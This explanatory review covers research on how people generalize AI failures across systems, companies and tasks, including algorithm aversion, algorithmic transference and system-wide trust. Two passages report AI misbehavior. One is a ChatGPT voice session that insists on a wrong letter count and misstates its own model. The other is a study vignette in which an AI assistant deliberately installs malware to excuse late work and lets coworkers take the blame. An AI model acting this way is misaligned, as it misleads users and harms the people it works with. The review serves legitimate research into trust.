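# How people generalize AI failures across models, companies and tasks

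## What it means to generalize an AI failure

People who see an artificial intelligence (AI) system make a mistake usually expect less of that system afterwards. Some also expect less of the same system on other tasks, of the same company's other products, of competitors' models, or of AI as a whole. Generalizing a failure means changing one's expectations of anything other than that system on that task. Researchers came to the subject by studying plant operators, who in the 1980s and 1990s had to decide when to leave automatic controllers running and when to take over. Chatbot users now face the same decision, and it has become harder because one product may run on several models, and one model may correct an essay and plan a trip in the same conversation.

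A small case from September 2026 shows how many different things one failure can lead people to doubt. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which a content creator who goes by "Husk" asks the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three, and it repeated that answer after every correction, even though it had spelled the word aloud with all four e's. It had also wrongly named GPT-6 as the model it was running on. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that ChatGPT Voice was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a more powerful model but had not done so in this conversation. OpenAI's announcement *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, published three days before the video, describes the same arrangement.

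Someone who watches the video might now doubt:

- this answer and nothing else
- the task, meaning any question about the letters in a word
- the model version, GPT-Live-1, whatever the task
- the product, ChatGPT, including the parts of it that run on other models
- the company, OpenAI, and whatever it releases next
- all AI, including chatbots that OpenAI had no hand in

The list combines two scales, one for systems and one for tasks. A viewer can decide that no chatbot can count letters and still use GPT-Live-1 to translate a menu, while another might stop using GPT-Live-1 altogether but keep counting letters with a competitor's chatbot. Landymore goes straight to the last item, all AI, and treats the video as a reminder that chatbots in general remain "as prone as ever" to getting simple questions wrong.

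A viewer who believed what the voice said about GPT-6 would expect less of a model that took no part in the conversation, and would not think of this as generalizing. People can be wrong about what failed, so an experiment has to establish what they think failed before it can measure how far their doubt spread. People also have to notice a failure before they can generalize from it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, about the ways these agents go wrong. The failures that users rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

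### Trust, belief and reliance

"Losing trust" in an AI can mean a change in a person's attitude, beliefs or behavior. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, defines trust as an attitude: a person's sense that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. A belief is an estimate, such as "it gets about seven in ten right". Reliance is the behavior of using the system's output. The review connects these with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow.

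Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured trust, belief and reliance in the same experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 American participants worked with a simulated AI assistant that checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about pictures. For trust, participants rated their agreement with "I trust the system that will assist me" from 1 to 5. For belief, they estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the AI would answer the next question correctly. For reliance, they chose whether to answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it. The questionnaire's designers also label the item "I can rely on the system" as reliance, but it is a rating, so it belongs with trust. In other experiments, people see the AI's advice first and may override it, and reliance is measured as the share of advice they keep.

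People lose nothing by giving an inaccurate rating, so some experimenters attach money to the answers. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Before each result appeared, participants predicted whether the tool would succeed and earned 10 cents if they were right. They then stated the most they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Because the bid doesn't affect the price, participants gain nothing by bidding more or less than the chance to use the tool is worth to them. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid 50 cents times their estimate of the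 tool's chance of success.

Average bids were 27 cents among people who had seen one error in ten, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. If bids reflected only beliefs about success, they would imply estimated success rates of 54, 48 and 42 percent, while the tool had just succeeded 90, 70 and 50 percent of the time. Bids are closer to reliance than ratings are, but they probably reflect more than beliefs about the tool. Participants had to write the descriptions for the new diagrams themselves, so a low bid may reflect doubt about their own work, and cautious people bid less whatever they believe.

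The three do not always change together in ordinary life either. An American small-business owner interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) had asked a chatbot for an investor presentation on a short deadline, did not get it, and had to make it herself. She wrote to the chatbot that she could not do this with it right now, but she kept using it because it had helped her with things that mattered more. Lee and See describe the opposite case, in which operators trust a machine and intend to use it but may lack the time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An experiment that finds lower trust therefore does not by itself show lower use.

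### The transfer ratio

To compare studies that used different scales and different failures, it helps to express the spread of a failure as a fraction. The transfer ratio is the change in expectation for another model, company or task, divided by the change for the one that failed:

transfer ratio = change for the other ÷ change for the one that failed

Suppose people rate their trust in AI models from 0 to 100. After a failure, trust in the failing model drops by 20 points and trust in a rival company's model drops by 5. The transfer ratio is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. A ratio of 0 would mean that trust in the rival did not change, and a ratio of 1 that it fell as much as trust in the failing model. The ratio is negative if trust in the rival rises.

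Both changes have to come from the same kind of measure, since dividing a drop in rated trust by a drop in bids gives a meaningless number. The ratio also hides the size of the losses. Losses of 2 points and half a point give 0.25 again, although they are too small to change anyone's habits. And if the failing model loses almost nothing, the denominator is near zero, so chance differences of a point or two can change the ratio greatly. Studies should always report the two changes alongside the ratio.

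### Three questions that studies mix

Researchers can test whether people generalize from a failure at all, whether they generalize more when an AI failed than when a person did, and whether they generalize more than they should. A study can answer one of these questions without answering the other two, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

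Testing whether a failure spreads at all means testing for cause, which requires a comparison group that saw no failure. Ratings drift during an experiment for reasons unrelated to errors, such as boredom or a second look at a question that people first answered generously. In the earlier example, trust fell by 20 points for the model that failed and by 5 for its rival. Suppose that trust in the comparison group also fell, by 2 points for the first model and 4 for the rival. The failure then accounts for 18 of the 20 points and only 1 of the 5, and the transfer ratio falls from 0.25 to about 0.06.

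*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) has the right structure, although it studied a human's failure. It compared a technician who failed while working with an AI system with one who did not, and participants rated their trust in the technician, the AI and the team separately. Failure lowered all three measures of trust in the technician, but no change in the ratings of the AI or the team was statistically significant. Readers can therefore see which target lost trust and against what baseline, though the result doesn't prove that the AI lost none. The bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues had no group without errors, so it can show that five errors had a larger negative effect than one, but not how large the effect of the first error was.

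Testing whether people generalize more from an AI's failure than from a person's requires four groups: an AI that fails, an AI that does not, a person who fails and a person who does not. The finding that people do generalize more from an AI's failure is called algorithmic transference. A study without the two human groups may find a large spillover but cannot show whether it is larger for AI than for people, since one bad plumber may also make people trust other plumbers less.

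Judging whether people generalize too much or too little requires a standard from outside the experiment for how much one system's failure actually reveals about another. People over-generalize if the transfer ratio is higher than that standard and under-generalize if it is lower. Most experiments either supply no standard or assume one. Biswas and colleagues found that people who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next task 3 to 4 points higher. They compared this with a rational benchmark of zero because the tasks were unrelated. But as far as participants knew, they were using the same assistant each time, and someone with no other information could reasonably expect worse travel plans from an assistant that had checked grammar poorly. The result therefore shows that estimates carry over between tasks, but not whether they carry over too much.

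### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known finding about machine errors. In its five experiments, people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 participants in a university laboratory played admissions officers and estimated how well real business students later performed. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more students. The experiments did not directly address how people generalize failures across models, companies or tasks.

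Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for relying on their own estimates. Yet people who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not. Their confidence in it was also lower, at 2.49 on a five-point scale among those who had watched only the model, against 3.04 in the control group. The drop in choices appeared in all four experiments that varied what people saw. Seeing a human's errors, which were larger than the model's, significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four.

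Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Consistent with this, the control group of Dietvorst and colleagues had more confidence in the model (3.04) than in their own forecasts (2.70). The preference disappeared when people saw the model's errors, so their loss of confidence was not a general dislike of machines.

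These experiments did not test generalization, because participants were never asked about a different algorithm. They saw one model err at a task and then decided whether to use the same model for the same task. The model was a formula based on past students' records. The instructions said "thoughtful analysts" had built it, and participants at the time had no reason to picture anything like a chatbot. The experiments are therefore not evidence that one bad answer from ChatGPT turns people against AI.

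Algorithm aversion can make AI failures seem to spread further than human failures when they don't. Suppose an error lowers trust in an algorithm by 20 points and trust in a person by only 8, and that trust then falls by 5 points for a second algorithm and by 2 for a second person. The transfer ratio is 0.25 in both cases. The second algorithm loses more trust than the second person only because the first algorithm lost more to begin with.

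### How specific trust can be

Researchers, including Biswas and colleagues, commonly divide trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines before seeing any particular one. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the stakes or the workload. Learned trust comes from experience with a system or from what a person has heard about it. Generalizing a failure mainly involves learned trust, but the other layers can produce similar patterns. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people with a higher general readiness to trust automation rated the AI more highly before it had answered anything. So if a survey finds that people who distrust one company's model tend to distrust another's, the respondents may be wary of automation in general rather than generalizing a failure from one model to the other.

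Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust depends on the machine's separate functions and modes rather than on the machine as a whole. Temporal specificity describes whether trust changes with the system's short-term performance or only with its long-run record. Low functional specificity means a transfer ratio near 1 between one function and the next. Its extreme form is system-wide trust, in which a person trusts or distrusts several separate aids together. Lee and See recommend high specificity because it makes trust more likely to match what a given part can do at a given moment. But if two functions depend on the same faulty component, a person who judges each on its own record will be slow to suspect the second after the first fails.

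They also report that, in research on trust between people, general and specific trust seem to have no reliable relationship. Trust in a supervisor, for example, depends on different things than trust in the organization. If the same holds for machines, researchers can't use a question about "AI" to measure trust in one model, yet many questionnaires mix questions about the two. Mittal and colleagues asked how failures affect people's willingness to keep delegating. Low willingness could reflect doubt about that kind of task, that agent or agents in general, and it is only an intention, which people may not act on. Anthis and colleagues took bids on one diagram tool, but their before-and-after survey included the statement "Using AI increases my productivity", which covers every AI the respondent has used.

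### Five views of where the doubt goes

On the broadest view, one failure lowers trust in all AI, so someone who watched the "seventeen" video would expect less even of chatbots from OpenAI's competitors. Research on cockpits and control rooms suggests instead that people trust or distrust whatever they see as one system, so when one tool fails, they also lose trust in the tools that appear with it. Other researchers think people judge AI mistakes as they would a person's. Miscounting the letters in a short word would then be especially damaging, because a person who can't do that presumably can't do harder things either. Users may also carry one estimate of a system from task to task, in which case the miscount would lower their expectations of the same assistant's travel plans. Finally, people may base their trust on the company or product, so a mistake by GPT-Live-1 would reduce trust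 in GPT-6 because both are called ChatGPT.

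## The view that one failure counts against all AI

On the broadest view of how failures spread, people treat AI as a single category and count each failure against all of it, because few of them know how one system differs from another. A news report may say only that "an algorithm" made a mistake. Someone who reads that an algorithm wrongly cut a disabled woman's care knows little about the algorithm in the next state, except that it is also an algorithm. If a caseworker had made the same mistake, the reader would know from experience with people that other caseworkers may be more careful.

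Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) provide the main evidence for this view in *Algorithmic Transference*. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, they found that people generalized an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalized a person's failure to other people. The article first appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Participants had in mind AI software that government agencies use for jobs such as calculating benefits and detecting fraud.

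### Thirteen experiments on government algorithms

In Study 1a, 205 people read a shortened news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. She had received 56 hours of home care a week until a new calculation cut this to 32 without explanation. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and half that a person had. The first group rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm used by Kentucky would be to calculate disability benefits wrongly, and the second group rated the same for a person employed by Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

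The other experiments varied the program, the place and the participants. Higher numbers in the table mean that participants thought wrong decisions more likely.

| Study | Failure in the story | What participants rated next | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Disability benefits, Arkansas | Disability benefits, Kentucky | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| 1b | Universal Credit, United Kingdom | Social Security, Arkansas | 4.81 | 4.30 |
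| 1c | Unemployment fraud checks, Michigan | The same checks in their own state | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| 2 | Unemployment benefits, Michigan | Unemployment benefits, Arkansas | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| 3 (standard version) | Unemployment benefits, Michigan | Unemployment benefits, Arkansas | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| 4 | Universal Credit, United Kingdom | Social Security, Arkansas | 4.69 | 4.23 |
| 5 | Disability benefits, Michigan | Disability benefits, Ohio | 5.39 | 4.60 |
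| 6a | Disability benefits, Michigan | Disability benefits in their own state | 5.32 | 4.77 |
| 6b | Family assistance, Michigan | Family assistance in their own state | 5.24 | 4.24 |
| 6c | Consumer complaints, federal bureau | Consumer complaints in their own state | 5.32 | 4.40 |
| 7 | Unemployment benefits | Unemployment benefits elsewhere | 5.14 | 4.46 |
| 8 | Child-abuse monitoring, Allegheny County police | Rhode Island police | 5.42 | 4.45 |

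The remaining experiment repeated Study 1a with residents of the state in the story and found the same result. Study 1b used a nationally representative American sample, and Study 1c used people who had trained or worked in computing, so the gap is not limited to people who know little about technology. The gap was modest but consistent, at about 0.35 standard deviations in Studies 1a to 1c. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human story about 60 percent of the time.

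The algorithm's ratings were lowest in Studies 1b and 4, where the failure had happened in another country and in a different benefit program. This may mean a failure counts for less the further away it is. But participants may also have thought Social Security was easier to calculate, and no experiment varied distance alone.

In every experiment by Longoni and colleagues, the second algorithm did much the same kind of work as the first. They did not test whether a benefits algorithm's failure made people expect less of a translation program or a driverless car. Their experiments therefore address whether people generalize a failure from one system to another within a task, which is a narrower question than whether one failure counts against all AI.

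### The out-group account

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap with social identity theory, which describes how people sort themselves and others into groups. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, which psychologists call out-group homogeneity. They also generalize more readily from one member of a group when they think the group's members are alike. If people regard algorithms as an out-group, they should generalize more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one clerk's failure to other clerks.

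In a separate survey, 300 people rated how much they belonged to the same group as various algorithms and human workers. On a scale from 1 to 7, the humans averaged 5.34 and the algorithms 1.86. This only weakly supports the theory, since people would presumably rate household appliances just as low. It confirms that people don't count algorithms as fellow humans, but doesn't show that this is why algorithms seem alike to them.

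Study 2 measured perceived homogeneity directly. After rating the second algorithm or person, 502 participants rated how similar such algorithms, or such people, were across the country. The average was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people, a larger gap than the 0.67 points in expected errors. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to split the gap in expected errors into a part associated with perceived homogeneity and a remainder. The first part was 0.48 points, and the remaining 0.19 was small enough to be due to chance.

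People who saw more similarity between the algorithms also expected more errors, but the analysis can't show which belief came first. Participants answered the similarity questions after predicting that the second algorithm would fail, so some may have described the algorithms as alike because that fitted their prediction.

The same study tested whether ignorance explains the effect. Participants took a 16-question multiple-choice test about AI and algorithms and got 9.9 answers right on average. Neither the gap between algorithms and people nor the difference in perceived homogeneity was smaller among high scorers. Longoni and colleagues note that their test didn't cover everyday experience with products such as Siri and Alexa. Someone who can't define an algorithm may still know from use that one assistant handles directions better than another. The result is therefore a reason to doubt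 that teaching people how AI works would reduce generalization, but it provides little evidence about the effect of using several systems.

In Study 2, the researchers also considered a competing explanation for the gap. People might attribute a person's mistake to a bad day, which is no reason to doubt other people, but attribute an algorithm's mistake to a lasting fault that other algorithms might share. The researchers measured whether participants saw the causes as internal or external to the algorithm or person, and found that this did not account for the gap. But they asked why the algorithm or person carried out the task, for instance whether from "intrinsic motivation", rather than why the calculations were wrong. They also did not ask whether the cause was likely to last. Their results therefore do not rule out the lasting-fault explanation.

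### What people expected before the failure

None of the main studies included participants who read about no failure, so people may have thought algorithms more error-prone from the start. In Study 1a, the average ratings were 5.3 for Kentucky's algorithm and 4.8 for its employee. If participants would have given the same ratings without reading the story, the story had no effect. If they would have given both a 4.3, the story raised the algorithm's rating by a full point and the employee's by half a point.

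Research on what people expect of machines doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. *To Err is (Not) Human* reports four studies on the belief that an AI is more likely than a person to make a severe error, which would support the first case. But in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not yet seen a forecasting model err had more confidence in it than in themselves. Prior expectations probably depend on the task, and well-publicized benefit scandals may have lowered them for government algorithms.

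Longoni and colleagues tried to control for such expectations in Studies 2, 3 and 5 by telling everyone that between 35 and 40 percent of benefit calculations are inaccurate. This gave participants a common starting point, but the figure was an average that did not distinguish algorithms from people. Someone who believed that algorithms make more mistakes could accept the figure and still assume that the error rate was above average for algorithms and below average for people. The rating scale was also ambiguous, because "likely to make wrong calculations" might mean that most calculations will be wrong or that at least a few will.

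Study 3 provides better evidence. Its 403 participants read about the failure in Michigan, and half of them also read a note explaining that states use different contractors. Without the note, the second algorithm's rating was 5.28 and the second person's was 4.39, a gap of 0.89. With the note, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, and the gap of 0.19 was no longer statistically significant. The note did not mention accuracy, so it should have left most of the gap in place if the gap had come only from a belief that algorithms make more mistakes than people. The drop therefore suggests that participants used Michigan's failure to judge Arkansas's algorithm.

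However, besides the fact about contractors, participants read in the note that the algorithms "share very few similarities" and that it would be "hard to group these algorithms in one homogeneous group". They could easily guess from this that they were not supposed to judge the second algorithm by the first. In a follow-up check, the note lowered ratings of how alike the algorithms were from 5.34 to 2.63, but that mostly confirms that people understood it. The note had no effect on ratings of the second person. This fits the theory, because people already think of people as varied, but it also means that the human groups can't show how much of the change in ratings of the second algorithm came from participants following a hint.

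Some of the effect may also remain after the note. Judging from the published test statistics, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6 points, which includes the 0.48-point gap in Study 1a. Study 3 is good evidence that perceived homogeneity matters, but weaker evidence that a plain statement about contractors would remove the whole effect. A clearer test would give participants only that statement and add groups that read about no failure.

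Study 4 shows why those extra groups are needed. Before reading about Universal Credit, 400 participants rated their discomfort with new technology on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap between algorithm and person grew with discomfort and was statistically significant only for people who scored above about 3.2. Uneasy people may generalize more from a failure, or they may already have expected more errors from any algorithm, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

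### Human oversight and brands

Two further experiments changed what participants rated after the failure. In Study 5, 304 people read about errors in disability benefits in Michigan and then considered a plan for Ohio. The average rating was 5.39 when an algorithm had failed and Ohio's algorithm would also decide alone, and 4.60 when a person had failed and another person would decide. A third group read that an algorithm had failed in Michigan, but that Ohio's would only make a first calculation and a person would make the final decision. Their average was 4.30, slightly below the rating for a person alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

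Longoni and colleagues conclude that oversight stops people from generalizing the failure, because they no longer regard the combination of a human and an algorithm as an out-group. A simpler explanation is that participants expected fewer wrong decisions because the person making the final decision could catch the algorithm's mistakes. They may have distrusted Ohio's algorithm just as much as the other group did. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask separately about the algorithm's first calculation, but participants rated only the chance of a wrong decision.

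In Study 7, 299 participants read about an algorithm, a person or a brand that had miscalculated unemployment benefits, and then rated another of the same kind. The average ratings were 5.14 for the second algorithm, 4.46 for the second person and 4.21 for the second brand. The difference between people and brands was not statistically significant. Brand failures can still spread, since earlier research found that a scandal at one fast-food chain can hurt a rival.

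Participants also rated who they thought had made the decisions, from 1 (algorithms) to 7 (people). The brand's average was 5.97, so most participants were picturing human employees. This limits what the comparison shows about AI companies, because a ChatGPT mistake is a failure of both a brand and an algorithm, and Study 7 included no such case.

### Willingness to apply for benefits

People usually can't choose whether an algorithm or a clerk will handle their claim, but they can decide not to file one. Participants in Studies 6a to 6c also rated how likely they would be to apply for a service if they needed it, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). On average, they said they would be less likely to apply when the failed and the new decision-maker were both algorithms than when both were people. The averages were 3.15 and 2.63 for disability benefits, 3.97 and 2.93 for family assistance (rated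 by parents and expectant parents), and 4.36 and 3.56 for consumer protection.

Respondents were answering about a hypothetical need, and someone who has lost a job may apply regardless of what they think of the software. Also, in the mediation analyses, only 24 to 30 percent of the extra reluctance was associated with a higher expected chance of mistakes. The rest may come from other objections to automated decisions, such as having nobody to argue with, which people could hold without having heard of any failure.

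Study 8 found the same pattern for trust in an institution. After a failure by Allegheny County's police in monitoring child abuse, participants rated their trust in Rhode Island's police on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.52 if Rhode Island used an algorithm for the work and 4.02 if it used a person. Only about a quarter of this difference was associated with the mistakes participants expected. Many people might distrust a police force that gave this job to an algorithm even if no such algorithm had ever failed, so the rest of the difference cannot simply be counted as distrust that spread from the first police department to the second.

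### An AI that sabotages its coworkers

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) made the missing comparison between chatbots and humans in *The AI Double Standard*, although they studied immoral acts rather than mistakes. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its late work, and coworkers took the blame for poor performance. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated the assistant and either all chatbot assistants or all human assistants.

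The ratings covered how likely the assistants were to behave immorally, how likely they were to behave morally, and how much moral concern they deserved. A typical question was whether they would save someone in danger at some risk to themselves. None of the questions concerned accuracy. A person might think an AI capable of sabotage and still trust its arithmetic, so the results apply to factual errors only by analogy.

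The second experiment, with 684 people, differed from the first in three ways. The assistant had a name, Ezal. Participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general" instead of assistants, and everyone rated both groups, whichever kind of assistant they had read about. The table shows the average ratings of how likely each group was to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group rated | After ordinary behavior | After sabotage | Change |
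|---|---|---|---|
| All chatbot assistants (Study 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| All human assistants (Study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (Study 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (Study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In Study 1, the sabotage counted against both chatbots and human assistants. Manoli and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two on any of their three measures. On moral concern, the changes were almost identical, at 0.37 points for chatbots and 0.36 for humans. On immoral behavior, the change was larger for chatbots and the difference came close to significance (p = .07), so the study does not establish that the two changes were equal.

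In Study 2, the sabotage significantly affected ratings of AIs in general but had no significant effect on ratings of humans in general. That alone doesn't prove that the two effects differ, but a direct test found that the effect was significantly larger for AIs on all three measures. The result also held when the researchers accounted for how each participant had rated the other group, so the story wasn't just making people gloomier about everyone.

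The table also shows that measuring opinions only after a failure can be misleading. After the sabotage, AIs in general still had a better rating than humans in general, 3.61 against 4.15. People had a lower opinion of human morals to begin with, so without the groups that read about ordinary behavior, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the human's act hurt opinions of humans in general more than the AI's act hurt opinions of AIs. The opposite mistake could occur with benefit calculations, where people may start with a lower opinion of algorithms.

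These comparison groups also make it possible to calculate a transfer ratio, which is the change in the group's rating divided by the change in the individual's. In Study 2, the sabotage raised the immorality rating of the AI called Ezal by 2.79 points, from 2.38 to 5.17, and that of AIs in general by 1.10, a ratio of about 0.39. For the human Ezal, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 2.88, or about 0.03. The paper's subtitle, *Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One*, is too strong, because participants blamed the AI Ezal much more than they blamed AIs as a group. The ratios for Study 1 are uncertain because the paper says the chatbot lost more standing than the human, but the averages it gives show the reverse.

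Manoli and colleagues suggest that AIs seem more alike than humans do, but they did not measure perceived homogeneity. They also changed three things at once in Study 2, so it is unclear why the human's act no longer affected views of other humans. Widening the group to "humans, in general" may have been enough. That group includes everyone a participant has ever met, and one more story about a bad colleague adds almost nothing to that experience. Most people have far less experience of AIs, so a single story can reasonably change their opinion more. If this explanation is right, the difference could arise even if AIs don't seem alike, and it should shrink as people get to know more AIs.

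A lower rating for "AIs, in general" also may not mean lower expectations of any particular AI. Participants may have had Ezal in mind when they rated the category, without expecting less of other systems. Manoli and colleagues didn't ask about any other specific AI. Longoni and colleagues did ask about a second system, but only one that did similar work. An experiment on whether a failure counts against all AI would have to ask about several specific systems that do different jobs, with and without a failure beforehand.

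### Alike, or unable to learn?

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the gap between AI and human failures differently in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In four experiments in different contexts, people generalized an AI's error more broadly than a comparable human error. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. People may expect a program that miscalculates someone's benefits to repeat the error until somebody fixes it, whereas a clerk can be more careful next time.

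These experiments add to the evidence that the gap exists, but comparing AI errors with human errors doesn't settle the role of prior expectations unless some participants see no error. The explanation is also incomplete by itself. A program's inability to learn is a reason to expect that program to fail again, but another company's program may never have had the fault. For one failure to count against other AIs, people must also believe that those AIs share the fault, or that inflexibility makes all AIs error-prone. Perceived homogeneity could produce the first belief, so the two explanations may work together.

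The two explanations make different predictions. If people generalize because they see AI as inflexible, they should generalize less after learning that AI systems can correct their own mistakes, even if they still think AIs are alike. Longoni and colleagues cite related research on a single system, in which bad advice reduced people's reliance on an algorithm more than their reliance on a human, unless the algorithm could learn. If people generalize because they see AIs as alike, they should generalize less after learning that AIs differ, whether or not they think AIs can learn. This happened in Study 3, where the note did not mention learning. An experiment that varied both pieces of information could show how much each belief contributes.

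Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, propose a third mechanism, which they call human-AI collective efficacy. It extends the idea of a team's confidence in its own abilities to a person working with an AI. Their experiment uses several tasks that people do with an algorithm's help and examines whether poor performance by one algorithm makes people avoid unrelated ones. They also consider whether divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, changes the effect. If they are right about the mechanism, a failure should mainly make people less willing to work with other AIs themselves. Someone whose writing assistant had failed might then avoid an AI budgeting tool, but would have no particular reason to expect more mistakes from an algorithm that calculates benefits on its own.

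## The view that trust follows what people see as one system

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have long asked whether a fault in one automatic device makes people doubt the others in the same airliner or factory. On the view that grew out of this work, distrust spreads through whatever people see as one system, but not beyond it. For example, an airline passenger who sees the oxygen masks drop for no reason may start to worry about the landing gear, but probably won't worry about the elevator at the hotel.

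System-wide trust means trusting or distrusting several automated aids together, while component-specific trust means judging each aid on its own record, so that only the faulty aid loses trust. Component-specific trust corresponds to a transfer ratio of 0, and complete system-wide trust to a ratio of 1. However, researchers also use the term "system-wide trust" when the working aids lose only a little trust. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) counts any loss of trust in the working aids as system-wide trust. A study that reports system-wide trust may therefore have found a ratio of 0.1 or 0.9.

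### The pasteurization plant

Early experiments found that people can trust each part of a system separately. In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the plant as having two pumps and a heater, each of which participants could run by hand or leave to an automatic controller. One of the three sometimes failed to carry out an action, while the other two worked perfectly. According to Lopez and colleagues, trust in one subsystem could change while trust in the others stayed the same.

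*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments with a plant of this kind. A fault affected trust over several trials. Participants also checked the controllers they distrusted more often than the ones they trusted. This may help to stop distrust from spreading to other parts of the plant, because someone who keeps checking a suspect pump can see that the pump, not the heater, is causing the trouble.

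Muir and Moray (1996) found a more exact boundary in *Trust in automation. Part II*, which reports two experiments that also simulated an industrial process. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same system or to other systems. For example, someone who caught a pump's controller setting the wrong flow might also doubt the flow reading on its display, but would still trust the heater. Distrust did not spread further even though any sign of incompetence lowered participants' trust in the automation, including signs that had no effect on the whole system's performance.

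### Gauges and their alarms

Fifteen years later, a series of experiments with simpler equipment found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to track a moving target, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges for signs of failure. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system, rather than judging each aid separately.

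People who form a single estimate of reliability for all their aids will trust the good ones too little and the bad ones too much. If one aid is right 70 percent of the time and another is always right, someone who averages them will expect both to be right 85 percent of the time. With three perfect aids beside the bad one, the average is 92.5 percent, and with seven it is about 96. If people simply average, then, a bad aid should do less damage to trust in the others as the number of good aids grows.

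Later experiments added more aids, partly because the faulty aid had made up half of the system in the first study. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reviews the series. In 2010, Rice and Geels used four gauges, dropped the flying task, and had the faulty aid miss real failures instead of raising false alarms, but distrust still spread. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges. One aid was right 70 percent of the time and the other seven were always right, yet people depended less on the seven as well. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark reported the same pattern in a journal article that year.

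In the eight-gauge experiment, the faulty aid raised false alarms for some participants and missed real failures for others. Tunstall and colleagues measured whether people acted when an aid raised an alarm and whether they left a gauge alone while its aid was silent. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the perfect aids, but false alarms had the larger effect on both measures. A likely reason is that a false alarm interrupts people, who then look at the gauge and find nothing wrong, whereas they may never learn about a miss unless they were already checking the gauge.

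### Why the plant and the gauges gave different results

Lopez and colleagues suggest that people need some freedom to treat aids differently. In many studies that found system-wide trust, participants had time pressure, a difficult main task, or a second task to do at the same time. People under that much pressure may have no attention left to track each aid separately. But the second task can't be the whole explanation, since Rice and Geels removed it and distrust still spread.

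Practice may matter too. Most participants in this research were students who used the equipment for about an hour. Lopez and colleagues found only three studies that ran over several days, two of them by Lee and Moray, and all three found component-specific trust. A PsyPost news article, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust within human machine teams*, reports that experienced fighter pilots who worked with several drones, one of them unreliable, similarly kept their trust in the reliable ones. Practice may not be the only reason, though, because air forces select pilots carefully and train them to watch many instruments at once.

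The plant and gauge studies also used different equipment. The pump and heater in the plant study do different jobs, and their faults have different effects. The eight aids in the gauge study all watch gauges, so they look like copies of one product, and someone who finds a fault in one copy has some reason to suspect the others. This is close to the out-group account of Longoni and colleagues, in which people generalize between algorithms because they see them as alike. Because the two studies differed in pressure, practice and equipment, comparing them can't show which of these mattered.

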